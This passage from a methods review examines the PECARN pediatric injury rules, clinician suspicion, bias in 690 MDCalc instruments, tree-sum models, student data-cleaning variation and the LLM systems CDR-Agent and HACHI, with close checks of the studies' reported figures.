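The 2022 reanalysis tested stability across models but not across definitions of the outcome, which can change the rule's sensitivity by about ten percentage points. Kornblith and colleagues used PECARN's definition, which was reasonable for a rule meant to find injuries needing intervention. But PCS is supposed to cover the framing of the question as well, and a hospital that cares about every injury would need to judge the rule against that broader outcome.

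How doctors record their findings can matter just as much. Tsang, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of PECARN as a clinical decision rule for CT imaging*, applied the rule to old records from a trauma centre in Hong Kong. It caught all 13 injuries needing intervention, but with so few cases the confidence interval for sensitivity starts at 60.7%. They report a specificity of 97.2%, more than double the usual figure, and suspect that doctors often didn't write down minor findings such as a single episode of vomiting. Anyone reviewing the records would then count those findings as absent.

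The published 97.2% matches the counts only if one leaves out 13 flagged children who never had an abdominal scan and went home without a known injury. Including them gives 94.4%, which is still implausibly high, so incomplete records probably explain most of the gap.

### The rule against doctors' own suspicion

A rule is worth using only if it improves on what doctors would do without it. Mahajan, Kuppermann and colleagues (2015) tested whether the PECARN rule did so in *Comparison of Clinician Suspicion Versus a Clinical Prediction Rule in Identifying Children*, using the same children whose data PECARN had used to derive the rule. Before seeing any scan, doctors had estimated each child's chance of an injury needing intervention, choosing from five ranges that started at "less than 1%." The researchers counted any estimate of 1% or more as suspicion.

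| | Injuries caught, of 203 | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PECARN rule | 197 | 97.0% | 42.5% |
| Doctors' suspicion | 168 | 82.8% | 78.7% |

The rule caught 29 more injuries than the doctors did, but it also flagged 4,238 more children without one, or about 146 for each additional injury caught. Under the 2022 team's weighting, in which a missed injury counts as much as about 290 needless flags, the additional injuries caught outweigh the additional flags. Someone more worried about radiation or crowded emergency departments might disagree, particularly if doctors scanned every child the rule flagged.

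However, doctors still scanned 33% of the children whose risk they had estimated at below 1%, and those 3,016 scans made up more than half of the total. If doctors had strictly followed their estimates, they would have halved the number of scans but initially left 35 children with serious injuries unscanned. The rule's practical value may therefore be that it gives doctors enough confidence to skip a scan they already think is unnecessary.

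The comparison favours the rule somewhat, because PECARN built it from these same children. The later results in other hospitals suggest that its high sensitivity isn't just overfitting. A fairer comparison would test the rule against doctors' estimates for children whose data weren't used to build it.

### A survey of 690 instruments

These studies all concern one rule. Singh and Kornblith also worked on a broader survey, led by Jed Keenan Obra, that did not have Yu as an author. In *Potential for Algorithmic Bias in Clinical Decision Instrument Development*, Obra, Singh and colleagues (2025) collected all 690 instruments listed in March 2023 on MDCalc, a website where doctors look up medical calculators and rules. They had full development papers for 652 of them. The typical instrument used five patient findings and came from a study of 853 people.

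The researchers looked for features of the development studies that could make an instrument less accurate for some groups of patients. Participants were 73% White and 55% male. Of the authors, 52% worked in North America and 31% in Europe. The developers of 177 instruments (26%) had to follow patients after their first visit to establish the outcome. People who are poor, lack a phone or speak another language may be harder to reach. The developers of the Canadian CT Head Rule, for example, left out patients they couldn't contact.

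These findings do not show that an instrument works worse for anyone. Obra and colleagues state that they found potential bias, and that only a difference in performance would establish actual bias. Some of their comparisons are also rough. They compared participants' race and ethnicity with those of the US population, though more than half of the studies' authors worked outside the United States. A Danish study with mostly White patients, for example, might represent Denmark well.

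The follow-up method is also an ambiguous warning sign. Studies that telephone families may lose those who are hardest to reach, but studies that rely on medical records alone, as PedSRC did, can miss injuries treated elsewhere. Developers have to choose between these errors or find the money to reduce both.

The survey of 690 published instruments doesn't test whether unstable rules are more likely to fail later. It excluded validation studies and relied on published descriptions, without the patient data needed to refit the instruments.

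It does, however, point to a problem that refitting can't solve, because every perturbed version of a dataset contains only people who were in the study. Suppose a rule catches 98% of injuries among the groups enrolled, but only 70% in a group that accounts for a fifth of all injuries and was never enrolled. Its true sensitivity is about 92%, yet every reanalysis could give a figure of 98%.

Riley and colleagues recommend checking stability separately in small groups, where predictions may vary widely from one bootstrap sample to the next. Wide variation is a sign that there are too few patients to support the model. This check cannot be done for a group with no patients, because there are no predictions to compare.

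External validation helps only if it includes the patients missing from the original data. The 2024 study excluded children whom doctors strongly suspected of having been abused, and those whose neurological disorders made examination impossible. It also took place entirely in major paediatric trauma centres, which Ma lists as a limitation for community and rural hospitals. Obra and colleagues recommend that developers test an instrument on groups underrepresented in its original data before it is officially approved for clinical use. They also want each instrument to be published with a standard summary for doctors, describing the patients whose data were used to build it and how well it performs in different groups.

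## Experiments on rule-building, data cleaning and language models

Members of the group have also run computational experiments, which need no new patients. Some are about how to fit a rule or clean the data it is based on. Others use language models to apply rules to doctors' notes or to help write new rules.

### Sums of small trees

The PECARN abdominal rule came from a search that grows a single decision tree, which is a clumsy way to express risks that add up. In *Fast Interpretable Greedy-Tree Sums*, Tan, Singh and colleagues (2022) give the example of an outcome that rises by one point if one finding is present, and by another if two other findings are both present. Two small trees can express this with three questions in total, but a single tree needs at least five because it has to repeat the other two questions under each answer to the first. The repeats also divide the patients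 into smaller groups, so the later questions are based on fewer children.

Their method, FIGS, grows several trees at once and adds up their predictions. At each step, it calculates the difference between each child's actual outcome and the summed prediction. It then compares every possible new question, at the end of an existing tree or the start of a new one, and adds the one that best explains these differences. The analyst caps the total number of questions. In the clinical tests the cap was at most 16, and 93% of 643 popular instruments on MDCalc are no longer than that.

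Infants can't report pain, so they may need a different rule from ten-year-olds, but fitting each rule only to its own age group wastes data when injuries are rare. Nasseri, Singh and colleagues (2022) address this with G-FIGS, a variant of FIGS, in *Group Probability-Weighted Tree Sums for Interpretable Modeling of Heterogeneous Data*. G-FIGS fits each group's rule to all the children and weights each child by the estimated probability of belonging to that group. A separate model estimates this probability from the child's findings, excluding age. For example, a child with a headache after a bicycle accident has findings typical of an older child and so gets little weight in the rule for under-twos. In the abdominal data, "abdominal pain" and "no abdominal pain" both raised the estimated probability that a child was two or older, presumably because doctors could get no answer from many infants.

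Nasseri and colleagues tested the methods on three PECARN datasets, covering abdominal injuries (203 among 12,044 children), head injuries (376 among 42,428) and neck injuries (540 among 3,313). They divided each dataset at random into 60% for training, 20% for tuning and 20% for testing, and did so ten times. For each method they averaged the best specificity it could reach on the test children while keeping sensitivity above a set level. These are the specificities for abdominal injury:

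| Method | Sensitivity above 92% | Above 94% | Above 96% | Above 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single CART tree | 11.8% | 2.7% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| FIGS | 32.1% | 13.7% | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| FIGS, separate rule per age group | 18.8% | 9.2% | 2.6% | 0.9% |
| G-FIGS | 29.7% | 18.8% | 11.7% | 3.0% |

At 96% sensitivity, G-FIGS cleared far more uninjured children than FIGS, but at 92% FIGS was slightly better. Each test set held only about 41 injuries, so the four sensitivity levels allow three, two, one and no missed injuries. With so few allowed, one injured child with unusual findings can change a result greatly.

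None of these rules comes close to the published one, which reached a specificity of 47% in the 2024 prospective study without missing an injury. Much of what G-FIGS learned evidently doesn't carry over to new children, since one of its rules had a specificity of 50.8% at 95.1% sensitivity on the abdominal data used to train it. On head injuries, at 92% sensitivity, G-FIGS reached a specificity of 42.0%, compared with 23.8% for FIGS, but separate FIGS rules for the two age groups reached 39.9%. Most of the gain therefore came from separating the ages, which doctors already do for head injuries.

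Tan and colleagues also checked the stability of G-FIGS by randomly swapping 1%, 2.5% or 5% of the outcome labels in the neck data. The method still selected similar findings. The neck data were the easiest of the three datasets for such a check, since one child in six had the injury. If swapping means reversing a label, swapping 1% of the labels in the abdominal data would add about 118 false injuries to the 203 real ones. Both papers state that the new rules need external validation before anyone uses them.

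### Nineteen ways to clean one dataset

Each of these experiments began with one cleaned version of the data. Cleaning involves judgment calls too, and the 2022 reanalysis checked only a few of them. Rewolinski and Yu used a graduate course that Yu taught at Berkeley in spring 2025 to see how much these judgment calls matter. The students cleaned PECARN's head-injury data, which covers more than 43,000 children, using the same documentation and advice from Kornblith. Of the 57 students, 19 allowed the use of their work.

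The students had to decide how to handle problems in the raw records. Some entries were blank because the question didn't apply, and others because somebody forgot to fill them in. Some coma scores didn't match the sum of their three parts, so one student might drop the child's record while another might correct the total. Some students kept less than a fifth of the variables, and others dropped nearly a third of the patients.

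Analysts can code even a single finding in ways that give very different counts. Among the 42,311 children in *Palpable signs of skull fractures on physical examination and depressed skull fractures*, clinicians recorded possible palpable signs of a fracture in 1,044, but marked the examination as unclear for 884 of them. An analyst who counts unclear as "yes" has more than six times as many suspected fractures as one who counts it as "no".

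Rewolinski and Yu applied one fixed rule to all 19 cleaned datasets and obtained "false negative rates" from 0.05% to 0.38%. They then resampled the patients in each student's dataset 100 times. The rates varied more between students than between resamples of any one student's data, partly because of a few outliers.

These rates can't be false negative rates in the usual sense, the share of injured children whom the rule misses, because a single miss among 376 injuries would already give a rate of 0.27%, well above the reported 0.05%. The denominator was probably all the children, or all the children the rule cleared. If it was all 42,428 children, a rate of 0.05% means about 21 missed injuries and a rate of 0.38% means about 161. The rule's sensitivity would then range from about 94% down to 57% depending on who cleaned the data, a much larger difference than the published rates suggest.

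The rule itself also needs checking, because Rewolinski and Yu appear to have swapped two of its criteria. They describe it as recommending a scan for altered mental status at any age, for signs of a fracture at the base of the skull in children under two, and for a fracture the doctor can feel in older children. In the published PECARN head rule, as *Identifying skull fractures after head trauma in infants with ultrasonography* describes it, a fracture the doctor can feel is a criterion for children under two, and a suspected fracture at the base of the skull is a criterion for older children. If the code contains the same swap, the error rates are for a rule that nobody uses. The comparison between students would still hold, since all of them got the same rule.

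Even with the right wording, this would be only part of the published rule. *Pediatric head trauma algorithm for head CT decision-making in the emergency department* lists six findings for each age group, and a child counts as low risk only if all six are absent. The shortened version counts a child who has lost consciousness but now seems normal as low risk, which may be why it misses so many injuries.

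In a second test, Rewolinski and Yu fitted a logistic regression to 70% of each student's data and tested it on the other 30%. They recommended a scan whenever the predicted risk of an important brain injury exceeded 1 in 313, the estimated lifetime risk of cancer from a child's head scan. Here the students' choice of variables could also affect the result. The middle half of the students' error rates covered a wider range than the middle half of the resampled rates for 14 of the 19 datasets. This is better evidence than the first test provided, because outliers have little effect on the middle half.

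Both tests, however, evaluated each student's data on the patients whom that student had kept. A student who dropped many children with incomplete records may have been left with easier or harder cases. Testing every model on the same children would separate the effect of cleaning on the model from its effect on the test.

Coursework by volunteers also may not represent the choices of experts. Under PCS, perturbations should be reasonable, but this was the first project of the course. The students had a doctor's advice but weren't working alongside one, and the paper describes no screening of their choices before the comparison. An experienced team would probably not discard a third of the patients. But Rewolinski and Yu cite studies in ecology and social science in which qualified teams also reached different conclusions from the same data. PECARN didn't publish its own cleaning code for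 the head rule, so nobody can tell how the students' choices compare with the originals. The study is good evidence that cleaning can matter as much as sampling, but the size of the effect among professionals is unknown.

### A language model that applies existing rules

A doctor also has to remember a rule and apply it correctly. Xiang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *CDR-Agent*, a paper with Kornblith and Yu among its authors, tried to automate this for 15 rules used in trauma care. The system works in three steps:

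1. Select: software converts the doctor's note and a description of each rule into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and picks the rules that are unusually similar to the note.
2. Extract: a large language model looks in the note for the findings that each selected rule needs, and the system discards rules that don't apply to the patient, such as children's rules for an adult.
3. Execute: ordinary computer code applies the rule to those findings.

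Because of the last step, the language model never has to follow the rule's logic, so it can't get the logic wrong. Xiang and colleagues compared the system with a simpler approach, in which they gave the same model (OpenAI's GPT-4o) the note and all the rules at once and asked for the answer.

They used two sets of notes. The first contained 400 artificial notes that GPT-4o helped write from PECARN's head and abdominal records, with no findings missing. The second, CDR-Bench, contained 144 notes that the paper describes as real, although 47 of them come from a collection of medical exam questions. Emergency clinicians decided which rules applied to each CDR-Bench note.

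| | Artificial notes, GPT-4o alone | Artificial notes, CDR-Agent | CDR-Bench, GPT-4o alone | CDR-Bench, CDR-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose exactly the right rules | 42.0% | 98.3% | 42.6% | 51.3% |
| Sensitivity | 81.8% | 98.3% | 93.6% | 68.3% |
| Specificity | 70.8% | 68.7% | 65.2% | 98.3% |
| Seconds per note | 4.12 | 1.22 | 8.70 | 1.16 |

The system was clearly better on the artificial notes. On CDR-Bench, it had much higher specificity than GPT-4o alone but much lower sensitivity, so the paper's claim that it outperformed GPT-4o alone on both measures is wrong for these notes. The sensitivity and specificity also cover only the rules that each method selected correctly, which leaves out many of the notes.

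The CDR-Bench figures don't measure missed injuries either. The notes had no reliable record of who was injured, so Xiang and colleagues had GPT-4o infer whether each patient had received the relevant scan. A sensitivity of 68.3% therefore means the system recommended a scan for about two-thirds of the patients GPT-4o labeled as scanned. Some of those scans may have been unnecessary. The high specificity also isn't evidence that the system can safely clear patients, because it too is based on inferred scans rather than injuries.

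### Findings missing from the note

The shift on CDR-Bench most likely comes from how the system handles missing values. When the language model can't find a value in the note, the code fills in one that doesn't trigger a scan. Xiang and colleagues did this to stop the model from inventing positive findings. They suggest that in practice a clinician could supply the missing information, but no clinician took part in their automated test.

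This default is risky in a rule that clears patients when every finding is absent. The paper prints its code for NEXUS, a rule for neck injuries with five findings, and the code sets each finding to "false" unless the record contains a value. If the model extracts nothing, the result is "Imaging not necessary", so a patient can appear safer simply because the doctor wrote less down. Treating missing findings as absent probably also caused the implausibly high specificity in the Hong Kong records.

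Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, tested an alternative in which a language model marks each finding as present, absent or unknown. Code then calculates every score still possible and prompts the doctor only for findings that could change the risk category. For the PECARN abdominal rule, such a system could flag a child on one positive finding, even if all the others were blank, but it would need seven documented negatives to clear a child.

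The experiment used six other instruments, 1,200 artificial cases and a simulated doctor. Treating missing findings as normal put 8.5% of patients in too low a risk category, compared with 0.1% when the system treated them as unknown and asked about them. The system asked an average of 0.92 questions per case, about half as many as it would have asked if it had requested every missing finding. The 8.5% is probably higher than it would be in practice, because Vera Zúñiga deliberately made half of the notes too incomplete to settle the category. But real notes are often incomplete too. Only 52% of 584 published case reports contained enough information to settle it, and for a common chest-pain score the figure was 13%.

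The team tested CDR-Agent with GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, both from 2024, and with the original GPT-4, from 2023. With GPT-4, sensitivity on CDR-Bench rose to 78.6% and specificity to 100%. The models of late 2026 are much stronger and would probably overlook fewer findings, but they can't extract findings that nobody recorded.

### Clinicians steering an AI agent

The group's most recent experiment gives the language model a larger role by having it help build the rule itself. *Human-AI co-design for clinical prediction models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, called HACHI. Its authors include Kornblith, Singh and Yan Shuo Tan, who led the work on FIGS, but not Yu.

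HACHI builds a short model out of yes-or-no questions about a patient's notes. An AI agent, a language model that can run statistical software, picks out phrases associated with the outcome and turns them into candidate questions. It answers each question for every patient, refits the model, and keeps a new question if the model's predictions improve. After each round, doctors and data scientists review the questions, the agent's answers and the patients it got wrong. They can rewrite the agent's instructions, remove patients or change the statistical method. UCSF's *How New AI Framework Can Help Doctors Build Better Tools* (2026) reports that the reviews took less than eight hours in total, for a process that often takes months.

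The main test used notes on 400 children with a traumatic brain injury and 400 without, from two hospital campuses, in Oakland and San Francisco's Mission Bay. Kornblith was the clinician on the team. The table shows each round's discrimination (0.5 is chance).

| Round | Discrimination | Problem found | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | One question asked about a brain bleed, which doctors usually learn from the scan; another asked whether the note mentioned a coma score | Remove patients whose notes revealed a diagnosis or scan result; ask only about the patient's condition |
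| 2 | 0.90 | A normal coma score raised the predicted risk | Accept a question only if its effect runs in the direction the language model expects |
| 3 | 0.90 | Discrimination was 0.93 in Oakland but 0.71 at Mission Bay | Give the two campuses equal weight |
| 4 | 0.91 | | |

The question about brain bleeds is the best argument for human review. The team had already tried to exclude notes written after the scan, but children transferred from other hospitals arrived with a diagnosis, and some notes timestamped before the scan contained its results. With those patients removed, the first model's discrimination fell to 0.88. An automated search for the best score would have kept the question because it predicted so well. *More Than "Means to an End"* (Sivaraman, Vossler and colleagues, 2026), a reflection by members of the team, suggests that they might have caught the problem sooner if everyone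 had been able to see when each note was written.

The final model uses loss of consciousness, altered mental status, headache, head trauma and normal gait. It had 81% specificity at 91% sensitivity, while the PECARN head rule had 56% specificity at 94% sensitivity. That comparison is weak for several reasons. PECARN designed its rule to find important injuries at close to 100% sensitivity, whereas HACHI's outcome was any diagnosed brain injury. A language model also had to reconstruct from the notes the findings that the PECARN rule uses, and the reference cited for them is a study of abdominal examinations. This may only be a citation error, but it leaves some doubt about what the team compared. The 95% intervals for specificity in the January 2026 preprint by Feng and colleagues also overlap, at 55% to 88% for HACHI and 0% to 61% for PECARN.

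The review process may also have inflated the score. The web page the team used between rounds shows the model's performance on held-out patients, so after four rounds those patients had influenced the model. A second case study, on kidney injury after surgery, partly avoids this problem because the team also tested its models on patients from a later period. Discrimination there rose from 0.61 in the first round to 0.76 in the last, compared with 0.67 for an existing risk score. Much of the improvement came after the team noticed that the default instructions had directed the agent to consider only the patients and not the type of operation.

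Missing findings are also a problem for HACHI's questions. One question used in training is whether the note mentions that the patient has a normal gait, so a child whose gait nobody recorded counts the same as one who can't walk straight. A doctor using the model at the bedside would instead judge whether the child's gait is normal.

Feng and colleagues examined some forms of stability. They ran the search from several random starting points and found that the wording style of the instructions mattered less than the limited number of patients. But loss of consciousness was the only finding that appeared in all four rounds, even though discrimination hardly changed after the second. Some change was likely because the rounds used different instructions, but several quite different short models evidently predict about equally well. Sivaraman and colleagues propose that AI tools borrow from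 PCS by showing users how the result changes under alternative analyses.

Another team might have steered the agent to a different model. Feng and colleagues call for studies of whether separate teams reach similar results, and for prospective testing before clinical use. The Berkeley course provides a design for comparing teams. Several teams would each work with the agent on the same notes, and all the resulting models would be tested on the same new patients.
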